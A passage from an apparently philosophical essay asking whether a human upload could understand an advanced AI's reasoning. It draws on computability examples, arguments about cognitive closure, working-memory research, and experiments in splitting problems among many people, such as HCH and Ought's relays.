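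The same can happen with a record far too long to take in. *Complex Novelty* discusses the busy beaver problem, which asks for the most steps a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can take if it starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2008 Yudkowsky reported that people believed the answer for five states was 47,176,870, and an online collaboration proved this in 2024. At one step a second, a person would need about eighteen months without sleep to run the five-state machine that lasts this long, and would see a marker moving back and forth over a growing mess of 0s and 1s.

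Mathematicians who studied the machine found that the mess clears from time to time and leaves a single block of 1s. When they ignored the steps in between and wrote down only the lengths of the blocks, they got 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114 and so on. These lengths follow a simple rule based on the remainder when the length is divided by 3. If there is no remainder, the next length is 5 times the quotient plus 6. If the remainder is 1, it is 5 times the quotient plus 9. If the remainder is 2, the machine soon stops. So 16, which is 3 × 5 + 1, leads to 5 × 5 + 9 = 34. After fourteen rounds the length is 12,284, which is 3 × 4,094 + 2, and the machine stops.

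A person who knows this rule can do in a few minutes what took the machine 47 million steps. They can also answer what-if questions. If the machine had started on a block of eight 1s, it would have stopped almost at once, because 8 leaves a remainder of 2. If a dog had carried out all 47 million steps, it would have produced the same record without learning any of this.

Another comment on *Complex Novelty* illustrates the difference with an imagined case in defense of Peer's woodwork. Peer has a theory of table legs, and on the 89,402nd leg he finds something crawling in the wood. His theory can't account for it, so he has to come up with a new one and test it. The surprise is useful to him only because it contradicts a theory he already had. The upload can study the AI's record in the same way, by guessing what some part of the program does, changing a stored number to see whether the result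 changes as expected, and revising the guess if it doesn't.

So the upload has a way out of the dilemma, but the argument for a yes now depends on what the upload can come to understand through study, since running the program only supplies the material. Universality guarantees that the upload, like the dog, can always get that material, but not that a human who studies it will find the pattern. Deutsch and Egan therefore still need their separate claim about what people can understand.

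### Processes with no known shortcut

Study helps only if there is something to find. One simple procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, the numbers are 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which is 10 steps. Starting from 28 takes 18 steps. Starting from 27 takes 111, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232.

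Nobody knows a formula for how many steps a starting number takes to reach 1, or a proof that every starting number gets there (the Collatz conjecture). To find out how long 27 takes, people have to do the steps or something very like them. They do understand why the numbers tend to fall. An odd number is tripled and increased by 1, then halved twice on average before it is odd again, so each round multiplies it by about ¾. This doesn't explain why 27 takes 111 steps, far more than its neighbours, and there may be no explanation other than the steps themselves.

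A short description is therefore not the same as a short explanation. "Start at 27 and apply the rule" describes the whole sequence in one line, but anyone who wants to find a later number still has to work through every step before it. Similarly, an AI's program and input may together be a compact description of everything it went on to do. The upload could have that description from the first day and be no closer to understanding the results.

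Most long calculations probably have some parts that a rule can shorten and others that have to be worked through. The rule for the five-state machine reduces 47 million steps to fourteen rounds, but it doesn't explain why the remainder that halts the machine first appears at 12,284. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to do the fourteen divisions.

The busy beaver problem also shows that no single explanation can cover every case. Suppose one program could work out, for any number of states, the longest time a machine can run before stopping. We could then test whether any machine ever stops by running it for the longest time possible for its size. If it was still going after that, it would never stop. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that there may be an endless series of deep insights that nobody could reduce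 to earlier ones or to any summary a mind could learn. He calls it suggestive but not conclusive, and his caution is justified because a machine might run for a very long time for no interesting reason.

If he is right, the series is endless for the AI too, and the AI would have to work through it one insight at a time. This wouldn't stop the upload from eventually matching the AI's understanding, as long as the upload can learn each insight. A calculation that has no shortcut wouldn't stop it either, because the AI would have no explanation that the upload lacks, as with a chess endgame that only a database can settle.

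The difficult cases for the upload are those where the AI has a shortcut. The shortcut might depend on a concept the upload never forms, just as someone who can only multiply and add might never form the concept of a quarter turn. Or the shortcut might still be very long. If a pattern shortens the record of a quadrillion steps by a factor of a million, a billion steps remain, and these may be no easier to grasp as a whole than the original record.

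The upload may also have no way to tell which kind of case they are in. No general method can determine whether a program has a faster equivalent, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. As of 2026, the Collatz process has no known shortcut, but nobody has proved that none exists. An upload who studied the record of the process for a million years without finding a shortcut would not know whether there was none or whether they were unable to see it.

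## Are some truths closed to human minds in principle?

Some philosophers think that certain facts have explanations no human could ever grasp. They argue that a human mind cannot form the ideas these explanations need, however much time it has.

### McGinn on consciousness

McGinn's 1989 essay *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. A monkey may be able to grasp what a rat cannot, and a person may be able to grasp what a monkey cannot. A property can be real even if a mind is closed to it, just as radio waves existed before anyone had the concept of them.

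McGinn imagines a mind that works the way David Hume thought human minds do, with every idea copied from something it has sensed. It might watch a puddle shrink in the sun and wonder where the water went, but it would never understand, because it could not form the idea of a molecule too small to see. So a mind can ask a question without being able to understand the answer. Hume was wrong about people, McGinn says, but human minds must work on some principles, and nobody has shown that those principles allow us to understand every answer.

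Colin McGinn thinks humans cannot grasp the explanation of consciousness. Since he rejects miracles, he assumes that some natural property of the brain makes it conscious, but he argues that people cannot form a concept of that property through either introspection or the study of the brain. Through introspection, they learn what pain is like but not how it depends on neurons, and introspecting more carefully would not help. When they study the brain, they find cells, chemicals and currents. To explain those, scientists propose more physical things of the same kind, so their explanations never reach experience.

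He adds an argument about bats, which find their way by echoes. People cannot form the concept of what echolocation is like, just as someone blind from birth cannot form the concept of how red looks. A full theory of how brains produce experience would cover bats, so anyone who understood it would seem to know what echolocation is like. Since people cannot know that, they apparently cannot understand the theory.

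The argument is weakest in assuming that understanding a theory about an experience requires having the experience. A colour-blind scientist can explain why a mixture of red and green light looks yellow to most people, and predict what happens when the proportions change. It is debatable whether this scientist lacks any understanding or only an experience. The argument also gives an AI no advantage over the upload. An AI that had never felt anything like echolocation would be as badly placed as the upload, and one with no experiences at all would be worse off.

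### The general argument from evolution

Other defenders of closure argue from the nature of minds rather than from a particular truth. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. The mechanism of heredity was a problem even before anyone knew the structure of DNA, because people were able to find it. Chomsky's example of a mystery for rats is a maze whose correct turns depend on prime numbers. He compares science with language. Children learn human languages quickly because they are born expecting a certain kind of grammar, but the same expectations would leave them unable to make sense of a language with a very different one. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, explains that Chomsky credits people with an inborn "science-forming faculty", which lets them form some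 possible theories but not others.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor calls a mind epistemically bounded if some truths are closed to it. Anything that thinks has some internal structure for thinking, unlike a brick, which has no beliefs, and Fodor found it hard to see how any such structure could leave every belief possible. He also held that all basic concepts are inborn and that people form new concepts only by combining those. As Vlerick points out, this seems to mean that Aristotle was born with everything needed to form the concept of a proton.

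Rees argues by analogy. A chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory and has no idea that there is anything to understand, and he suspects that people are in the same position towards some features of reality. (Deutsch replies that engineers could build a substitute for any brain organ people lack.)

These arguments have a common form:

1. The human mind is a product of evolution, with a structure that limits which thoughts it can have.
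2. The minds of other animals are also products of evolution, and some truths are permanently beyond them.
3. Some truths are therefore permanently beyond human minds.

Hardly anyone denies the two premises, but the conclusion does not strictly follow from them. Even if the conclusion is true, an AI might also be unable to understand any of the truths that people cannot.

### From a limited mind to an unreachable truth

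Vlerick accepts that there are ways of representing the world that no human could use, but he denies that this puts any part of the world out of reach, because different representations can pick out the same thing. He imagines one creature that locates points by coordinates and another that locates them by dividing an area into smaller and smaller frames. On a chessboard, the first creature might name the sixth column and the third row. The second would take the lower right quarter of the board, then the upper left quarter of that, then the lower right quarter of that, and arrive at the same square. Each creature might find the other's method unintelligible, but both can locate every square.

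*The end of science?*, by Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), describes a real case from physics, in which there are two ways of doing quantum mechanics. Most physicists use wave functions, but a few use Wigner functions, which resemble a map of probabilities except that some of the values are negative. Both make the same predictions, so a mind that could use only one would not be cut off from the quantum world.

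This is enough to show that closure does not follow from the fact that minds have a structure. Vlerick claims only this, not that people are free of closure. Some structures do put things out of reach. For example, the machine with ten states cannot check brackets nested eleven deep, however the brackets are described.

Understanding something takes more than being able to refer to it. Someone who uses Roman numerals can refer to every whole number from one to a thousand, but will find it much harder than a user of Arabic numerals to see why a number is divisible by nine exactly when its decimal digits add up to a multiple of nine. That person could learn Arabic numerals, but if an AI had a notation that no human could learn, the upload might be able to refer to everything the AI refers to and still not understand some of its reasons.

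### Whether people are like other animals

The comparison with chimpanzees assumes that people stand to some greater mind as chimpanzees stand to people. Boudry and colleagues suggest instead that other animals may be like adding machines, which can only add, and people like universal computers, which descend from adding machines but can run any program. If so, the limits of other animals are poor evidence about the limits of people.

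That comparison is no better supported than Rees's. People with notebooks can carry out any program, but they may not understand it. Boudry and colleagues would need to show that human understanding is open-ended too, which the example of the computer does not establish.

They have better evidence from history. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and noted that human brains had evolved among middle-sized objects, at low speeds and in weak gravity. A pessimist among the aliens might have concluded that people would never understand curved space-time unless their biology changed. Human biology has changed very little since then, yet physicists now understand curved space-time.

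Philosophers have made the same mistake about specific truths. John Locke thought that people would never attain the true science of matter, and McGinn, who admires Locke, concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong. Immanuel Kant held that human minds can conceive of space and time only as absolute, and Vlerick observes that relativity would then have been unthinkable. So claims that people can never understand some particular thing have a poor record. The general claim that there is something they can never understand is harder to test against history, because the record includes truths that people once found unthinkable and later grasped, but not those they have missed altogether.

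### Having a theory and grasping it

Much of the dispute is about what counts as failing to grasp a truth. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes two conditions. People are representationally closed to a property if they can never produce the true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively, even when the theory is available to them. One can occur without the other. Medieval astronomers had an excellent grasp of Ptolemy's false theory that the Sun goes round the Earth. Future scientists might have a true theory of consciousness that makes accurate predictions but that none of them can grasp intuitively.

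McGinn concludes that people can never reach the correct theory of consciousness, but much of his evidence is that the subject is bewildering. In a later book he writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". Bewilderment might show that people couldn't grasp the theory intuitively, but not that they could never produce it. Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of inferring the second from the first. Their charge fits these remarks better than his 1989 essay, whose argument about introspection and the study of the brain concerns how people form concepts, not how they feel.

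Distinguishing between having a true theory and making sense of it is a good reply to McGinn, but it does not help the upload much. A cooperative AI can give the upload the true theory, but an upload who could never make sense of it would only be deferring to the AI.

How serious this is depends on how much an intuitive grasp has to include. Boudry and colleagues use the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can describe it exactly, but probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube. They can still work out its properties by extending what they know about cubes. Dragging a square out of its own plane makes a cube, and dragging a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract. The starting and ending cubes have 8 corners each, so the tesseract has 16. It has 32 edges, 12 from each cube and 8 traced out by the moving corners. The same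 method gives the numbers for five dimensions. Someone who can do this can explain the numbers, answer what-if questions and go on to new cases, which is understanding by the definition used here. That understanding doesn't require a mental picture, so being unable to form one is not a failure to match the AI.

Boudry and colleagues also think that an intuitive grasp can improve. Their test case is quantum mechanics, which Richard Feynman said nobody understands. Beginners have to trust the mathematics, while experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they have calculated the right one. Analogies can help build this intuition. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that a particle cannot have a sharply defined position and momentum at the same time. This is easier to accept after thinking about sound. A sound has to last for a while to have a definite pitch, and a hand clap is too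 short. All waves behave like this, and in quantum mechanics a particle's momentum corresponds to a wavelength. Analogies can also build on earlier ones. Physicists once compared the atom to the solar system, and Newton had explained orbits by comparing a planet to a cannonball fired from a very high mountain.

From cases like these they conclude that any limit on understanding is more likely to resemble a swamp than a wall, with progress getting harder but never quite stopping. If they are right, such a limit would not stop an upload with unlimited time, which could keep going for as long as it takes. But the history of quantum mechanics, though good evidence that bewilderment can lessen, is only weak evidence that it always will. A century into the subject, physicists could not tell whether their progress would continue without limit or approach a level it never passed, like that of the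 learner whose gains halved every decade.

They also object that believers in closure consider only what the unaided brain can do, whereas scientists work with instruments, mathematics and computers. McGinn once gave flying as an example of something people cannot do, and Vlerick replied that people fly in aeroplanes. The upload has all such tools by assumption, but people can use a tool without understanding it, as a passenger can cross an ocean without knowing what keeps the aeroplane up.

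### Thoughts that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether the idea of thoughts wholly beyond ours makes sense, and asked what could count as evidence that a creature had them. Suppose a machine prints strings of symbols that nobody can translate. To have a reason to think the strings are statements and not mere patterns, people would have to work out what some of them are about and which ones the machine holds true, and by then they would have begun to translate them.

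Davidson thought that we cannot understand the idea of truth apart from translation. We explain what it takes for "Schnee ist weiss" to be true by saying, in a sentence of our own, that it is true if snow is white. His view counts against the natural answer that the strings might be true even if nobody could translate them.

Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines a community of people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They can talk and learn a good deal, but they can never understand general relativity, which would still be true if nobody else existed. One of them might suspect that there are truths none of them could ever understand. That person would be right, despite being unable to give an example, and a member who, like Davidson, called the suspicion meaningless would be wrong. Nagel thinks we can form the same suspicion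 about ourselves.

Nagel's example arguably makes a strong case that the idea of truths closed to human minds is coherent, but establishes no more than that. Nagel assumes that creatures could have a language and still face a permanent limit on what they can understand, and Deutsch would deny that such creatures are possible.

Davidson's argument also has less force against the kind of AI that matters here. He was mainly concerned with thoughts that cannot be translated at all, but an AI that people can question shares a great deal of language with them and might have only a few ideas that resist translation among thousands that don't. There would be evidence of such an idea if the AI kept answering a certain kind of what-if question correctly, in cases the upload could check, but none of its explanations enabled the upload to answer the next one. This would not prove that the upload could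 never learn the idea, but it would be a reason to think the idea existed.

### Why would an AI escape?

If having a structure is enough to put some truths beyond a mind, then some truths are beyond an AI too. An AI system's architecture fixes how it processes information, and its training history shapes what it looks for. Boudry and colleagues note that Fodor's argument applies to every finite thinking system, whether or not it evolved, so anyone who relies on the argument should expect AI systems to have blind spots of their own.

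McGinn later proposed that people understand things only by breaking them into basic elements and finding the rules for combining them, as a grammar does with words, and that consciousness cannot be explained this way. Vlerick objects that sciences built on statistics, such as epidemiology, do not seem to fit this pattern. Even if McGinn is right about people, an AI would do better only if it could understand things in some other way, and his argument does not show that it could.

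The truths that people and AI systems can understand might be the same, or one set might contain the other, or the two might overlap only in part. Two very simple machines illustrate partial overlap. Both read a row of marks. One has a pointer that switches between two positions at each mark, so its final position shows whether the number of marks is even. The other has a pointer that cycles through three positions, so its final position shows whether the number is a multiple of three. Neither machine can do the other's job, and it would be odd to call either more intelligent. Their combined results show whether the number is a multiple of six, which neither can determine alone.

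If the upload and the AI were related in this way, the upload could never understand everything the AI understands. But the AI would also fail to understand some of what the upload understands, so it would not be a higher form of mind. Other truths might need ideas from both, so that the two could establish them together while neither fully understood them.

The upload has one advantage over the simple machines because the AI can teach it. If different representations can capture the same thing, the AI can look for an explanation that uses only ideas the upload already has or can build. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so the AI and the upload would start with many ideas in common. The extent of this overlap is uncertain, since later training might lead an AI to ideas that no person has put into words. The evolutionary argument cannot settle the question, because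 it describes only the human mind.

### Proofs that people could not comprehend an AI

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to show that people could never understand some decisions of an advanced AI. He calls a decision incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any "100% accurate" explanation of it. His example is a system that approves or refuses loans by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted. Listing all hundred with their weights would be accurate, but the applicant would learn very little from the list.

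Yampolskiy sets the standard for explanation too high. A teacher can use a square of dots to explain why the first n odd numbers add up to n². The explanation is good even though it leaves out everything that happened in the teacher's brain. By Yampolskiy's standard, people do not understand their own decisions either, as he acknowledges when he points out that they cannot explain how they recognise faces.

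Yampolskiy supports the claim with a fact about compression. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits and only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give every ten-digit string its own shorter string. Similarly, he argues, some decisions have no explanation shorter than a full copy of the system that made them. The mathematics is correct, but it does not show which decisions have no shorter explanation. Where a decision has none, the AI has no shorter explanation either. Yampolskiy agrees that another AI asking for the explanation would face the same problem.

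He also argues that a human could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human brain has a finite number of states and those minds have far more. This would be right if understanding something meant having a separate brain state for each of its states. But a person can understand why the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*² for every whole number *n*, even though there are more whole numbers than brain states.

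His appeal to Gödel also applies equally to people and machines. He treats each decision as a mathematical statement and its explanation as a proof. Because some true statements have no proof, he infers that some decisions have no explanation. But an AI that reasons from the same axioms as a person cannot prove those statements either.

Some of his other arguments do concern a difference between people and AI systems, but they are not proofs. He predicts a barrier at ideas that need an IQ above about 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ scores rank people against one another, and no scale assigns them to ideas. His argument most relevant to the upload compares the seven or so items that people can hold in short-term memory with the trillion that a machine might hold, and likens people to simple automata that cannot recognise what a more powerful machine can. But he is writing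 about "unaugmented humans", whereas the upload has a notebook and unlimited time, and he allows that with infinite time people and superintelligent machines might belong to the same class.

In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, Charlesworth (2019) proves a more careful result about whether people could understand their own minds. He points out that Gödel's theorem cannot be applied directly to people, because it covers only systems that never contradict themselves. His theorem allows the reasoner to make mistakes. It states that for any reasoner, either no program can reproduce all of the reasoner's answers, or the reasoner cannot correctly answer a particular question about whether a certain program stops.

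The upload is a program, so there must be some question it cannot answer correctly. As in the proof about the halting problem, a program D can run an exact copy of the upload, ask it whether D will stop, and then do the opposite of what it predicts. The real upload would respond as the copy does, so it would either be wrong about D or never answer.

Charlesworth gets from this to a limit on understanding by using computer scientist Donald Knuth's criterion that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. But the upload in the example could understand perfectly well how D works and why any answer they give will be wrong. Their inability to give the right answer is not a failure to understand. An AI also cannot correctly answer a question of the same kind about itself, so the theorem does not put people at a disadvantage.

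The theorem applies to a reasoner who gets no outside help, although computers may count as part of the reasoner from the start. An upload who later acquires a new computer could use it to run a copy of their earlier self, see how it answers the question about D and give the opposite answer. The upload and the new computer together would then be unable to answer some other question correctly.

An earlier theorem comes closer to the case of a superior AI. In *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Charlesworth (2014) considers a reasoner who can prove certain facts about how reliably a piece of software determines whether programs stop. Such a reasoner can also prove that they correctly settle at least one case that the software does not. An upload could therefore never prove those facts about an AI that settles every case the upload can.

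This is a limit on certifying the AI as a whole by formal proof. It would not prevent the upload from understanding each of the AI's results, just as a student can understand every theorem in a textbook without being able to prove that its author never makes mistakes. The limit applies equally to one AI examining another. Charlesworth first published the theorem in 2006 in terms of what an agent can "understand", but removed the word in 2014 to make the statement clearer.

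## Can reasoning too large for one mind be broken into pieces that fit?

Some explanations might be out of reach because they have too many parts. People can hold and relate only a few items at once in working memory, and the upload has the same limit, since a larger working memory would be an enhancement. The upload can try to get round this by splitting a long explanation into small pieces and studying each one separately, or by sharing the pieces among copies of themselves. But somebody then has to put the pieces back together, which is difficult.

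### Four items at a time

The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates in *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010) that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in the central store of working memory. In one of his experiments, people learned some words in pairs and others singly, then tried to recall lists of these words while repeating the word "the" to keep them from rehearsing. They remembered about three units, whether the units were single words or pairs.

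The better-known estimate of seven comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). The two figures are compatible because people manage about seven items when familiar patterns in long-term memory help them, and about four when experimenters remove most of that help, according to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) explains that psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, but the exact number matters little here because an AI might be able to relate thousands of items at once.

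Understanding usually depends more on seeing how items relate than on remembering them. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that people have related limits on how many items they can keep active in mind and how many relationships they can keep active while reasoning.

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can relate. They gave bar charts of made-up data on everyday topics, such as cakes, to 30 academic staff and graduate students who all had experience with this type of data. The participants had to complete a sentence so that it correctly described the chart, then say how confident they were.

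Suppose people rate some iced cakes out of ten. Fresh chocolate cake gets 6 and frozen chocolate cake gets 5, so people prefer fresh by 1 point. Fresh carrot cake gets 8 and frozen carrot cake gets 4, so they prefer fresh by 4 points. The preference for fresh cake is 3 points stronger for carrot than for chocolate. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of one variable (fresh or frozen) depends on another (chocolate or carrot).

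Plain chocolate cakes are rated 6 fresh and 4 frozen, and plain carrot cakes are rated 7 and 4, so the preference for fresh increases by only 1 from chocolate to carrot. The increase is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, which is a three-way interaction. If that difference changed between, say, rich cakes and low-fat ones, that would be a four-way interaction. Showing a four-way interaction takes 16 ratings, and showing a five-way interaction takes 32.

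A chart with more variables also has more bars, so it might be harder only because there is more to read. The researchers therefore compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had eight bars in total, and matched four-way problems with pairs of three-way problems in the same way. The amount of reading was about the same, so any extra difficulty came from having to relate all the variables at once.

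Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way ones. On five-way problems they did no better than chance. "I kept losing information," one of them said, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study. The researchers concluded that four variables is about the most people can process together.

This is good evidence of a limit on how much people can relate at once, because the researchers designed the problems to prevent participants from splitting them up. For the same reason, we can learn little from it about what someone could do by splitting them up. With a pencil and enough time, a person can reduce the 32 ratings to 16 differences, those to 8 differences between differences, and so on down to a single number. That takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers.

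The person then knows how large the five-way interaction is, and understands the method well enough to say that raising any one rating by 2 would raise or lower the result by exactly 2. But they may still have no idea what the result means for cakes. They might only be able to offer a sentence about how much the change in a change in a preference changes, which they could check word by word without understanding it.

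Overloaded people also tend to drop part of the problem. An announcement of the study (University of Queensland, 2005) gives the example of a worker who simplifies a task, leaves out some factors and makes the wrong decision. An upload could do the same with an AI's theory and believe they had understood it. What-if questions about the missing factors would expose the mistake.

### Fitting more into each item

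The limit applies to the number of items, and an item can be almost any size. Cowan's participants remembered about twice as many words when the words came in familiar pairs. Learning to treat a group of items as one is called chunking.

Miller described a deliberate form of it, called recoding. Few people can repeat 110010111001 after hearing it once. But someone who has learned to convert binary digits three at a time hears 110, 010, 111 and 001 as 6, 2, 7 and 1. They remember 6271 and turn it back into binary when asked.

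The psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase tested how far practice could take this with a student named Steve Faloon, their co-author on *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). Faloon listened to random digits, read at one a second, and repeated them. At first he could repeat about seven, like most people. After some 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could repeat 79.

Faloon, a long-distance runner, turned groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. If a group made no sense as a time, he often used an age, so 893 became a very old man of 89.3. He then arranged the groups into larger groups so he could find each one again.

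When the researchers switched from digits to letters, he could repeat only about six consonants. He had learned to chunk digits as running times, which he could not do with letters, but his working memory had not grown.

For the upload this is mostly encouraging. They would have to build new chunks for each subject, but they have time to do it. If each of four chunks opened into four smaller ones, and each of those into four more, ten levels would cover about a million items. (Whether one brain could store everything needed for this is a question about long-term memory.)

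Experts seem to work much like this. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews research suggesting that expertise consists mainly of mental representations built up through practice. An expert recognises a situation and sees what to do, while a novice has to reason through it without knowing which details matter.

But practice does not help much without feedback. Sotala reports that weather forecasters, chess masters and physicists become good at their work, while stockbrokers and parole officers often do little better than beginners, because they rarely find out clearly and quickly whether they were right. An upload could therefore study for a thousand years without correcting its mistakes. The AI could prevent this by setting exercises and marking them.

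Chunking also hides what is inside each chunk. Someone who remembers a long number as a series of running times has to turn each one back into digits before checking whether the digits add up to a multiple of nine. If an explanation depends on how the contents of many chunks relate to each other, the upload needs a better way to group the material, and there may not be one that people can learn.

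### Five switches and a lamp

People can understand some explanations with more than four interacting parts. Suppose a lamp has five switches and is lit exactly when an odd number of them are on. Flipping any switch changes the lamp, but whether it turns the lamp on or off depends on the other four. Someone who knew the positions of only four switches could not tell whether the lamp was lit.

This is a five-way interaction, but a child who knows what an odd number is can understand it without a table of all 32 combinations. The child can explain why two flips cancel out and work out what a sixth switch would do.

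Now suppose an electrician tosses a coin for each of the 32 combinations to decide whether the lamp should light. Probably no concept could then replace the table of results, and an AI could do little more than look up each combination in it.

The worrying case lies between these. An AI might have a concept that makes sense of a hundred interacting variables, as "odd" does for the switches, but that concept might relate twenty simpler ideas that are hard to group. A person could check the concept against as many rows of the table as they liked. To use it as a single item, though, they would first have to learn it, which might require seeing how all twenty ideas fit together.

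Mathematicians often get past a similar obstacle by proving smaller results first. The square of dots makes a fact about infinitely many sums easy to see because each new border depends only on the square before it. Many hard concepts have turned out to be understandable in steps like these. We can't learn from Halford's experiment whether all of them are, because participants had a few minutes with unfamiliar problems and no chance to invent better concepts.

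### Asking copies of yourself

Copies would let the upload work on all the pieces at once. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the clearest model of this, called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person who receives a question can ask copies of themselves sub-questions, those copies can ask their own copies further sub-questions, and so on. Christiano wanted to use this to supervise AI systems, and in practice the "copies" would usually be programs trained to answer as a human would. In the thought experiment, they can be uploads.

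*Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research organisation Ought, which tested ideas of this kind, describes a setup in which each person has 15 minutes. That is enough to look up facts and do some calculations, but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Each person can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies, who work so fast that their answers seem to arrive immediately.

Each person works for at most 15 minutes. With one level of copies, up to 101 people work on the question for a total of about 25 hours. With two levels, up to 10,101 people work for a total of about 2,500 hours. That is more than a year of full-time work, and with five levels it is over a million years.

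Suppose the person at the top has to find out whether 341 divides 2³⁴⁰ − 1, a 103-digit number. They notice that 341 is 11 × 31. Because 11 and 31 have no common factor, 341 divides a number exactly when 11 and 31 both do. So the person asks one copy whether 11 divides 2³⁴⁰ − 1 and another whether 31 does.

The copy working on 11 asks a copy of their own what remainders the powers of 2 leave when divided by 11. That copy replies that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is 93 × 11 + 1, so the remainder returns to 1 after every ten doublings. Since 340 is 34 × 10, 2³⁴⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1, so 11 divides 2³⁴⁰ − 1. The copy working on 31 gets a similar reply. Since 2⁵ is 32, the remainder on division by 31 returns to 1 after every five doublings, and 340 is 68 × 5. Both copies send the answer yes to the top.

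The person at the top now knows that 341 divides the number. If the copies sent only the word "yes", that person cannot tell whether 341 would still divide it if the power were 345 or 350. If the copies also explained that the remainders repeat every ten doublings in one case and every five in the other, the person can see that every multiple of ten works, which includes 350 but not 345.

Christiano's standard for HCH is "epistemic dominance", which means that a reasoner knows everything a computation knows. The person who hears only "yes" meets this standard for the question they asked, because they know the answer, but they don't meet the standard for understanding until they also have the reasons.

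HCH could fail to help the upload because everything that comes back to the top has to fit into one human mind. The person at the top can understand the copies' work if they can condense it into a few ideas, as they did with 341. Otherwise, HCH as a whole might correctly answer every what-if question even though no one in it could say why, much as the room in Searle's argument gives fluent replies that the man inside cannot read.

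Copies of the upload also add less than they seem to. They have the same abilities as the original, so if one of them came to understand an AI's theory after a thousand years of study, the original could do so by studying the same way. If no copy could ever understand the whole theory, making a billion of them would not change that. Copies save calendar time, and they make unusually good teachers because they think like their pupil, but an upload with unlimited subjective time could do all their work alone.

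### Passing a problem on every ten minutes

Ought tried a version of this with ordinary people from September to November 2018, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020). A programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed their code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. That person also had ten minutes, and the relay continued until someone found the answer.

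The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers, and the answer is 190,569,291. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a typical problem.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, and more than five people worked on 25 of them. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and solved four. Three players solved one of these by quickly building on one another's work. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only about one part in a hundred million, which did not count as a solution.

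The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made a lot of progress, but one line of the code recorded the first digit wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, someone had to understand both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

One player recalled that some problems came with ten pages of notes, which could take a whole turn to read. This player did best when an earlier player had left a clear next step that made sense on its own. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, and anyone could write that test without knowing what it was for.

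Passing work along is "probably" less efficient than letting one person finish it, according to Goldhaber and Evans, at least when the players have had no practice. They hedge because they did not run a careful comparison with people working alone. They also could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the difficulty. More experience might have made players much better at splitting up the work. In 2019 Ought moved on to software called Mosaic, which divides a question into a tree of sub-questions so that each person sees only their own.

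An upload would not have to stop after ten minutes, and a copy with an afternoon to work would probably have found the faulty line, so these failures are weak evidence of what an upload could achieve. The reason for them still matters, because some errors are visible only to someone who can see two large things at once. If an AI's theory required someone to relate twenty unfamiliar ideas at once, a longer turn might not be enough.

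A chain of people can also improve something that none of them understands. Goldhaber and Evans cite *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, which describes an experiment where each participant could pass on only limited advice about using a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, possibly because that person experimented less. A long line of copies might likewise end up with an excellent method but no explanation of why it works.

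### A million moves without a mistake

Splitting work into very small steps can be extremely reliable when someone already knows the right procedure. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

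The researchers gave the model a rule for choosing the next move and asked for one move at a time. They repeated each request until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes, and they rejected replies that showed signs of confusion. The system made more than a million moves without an error.

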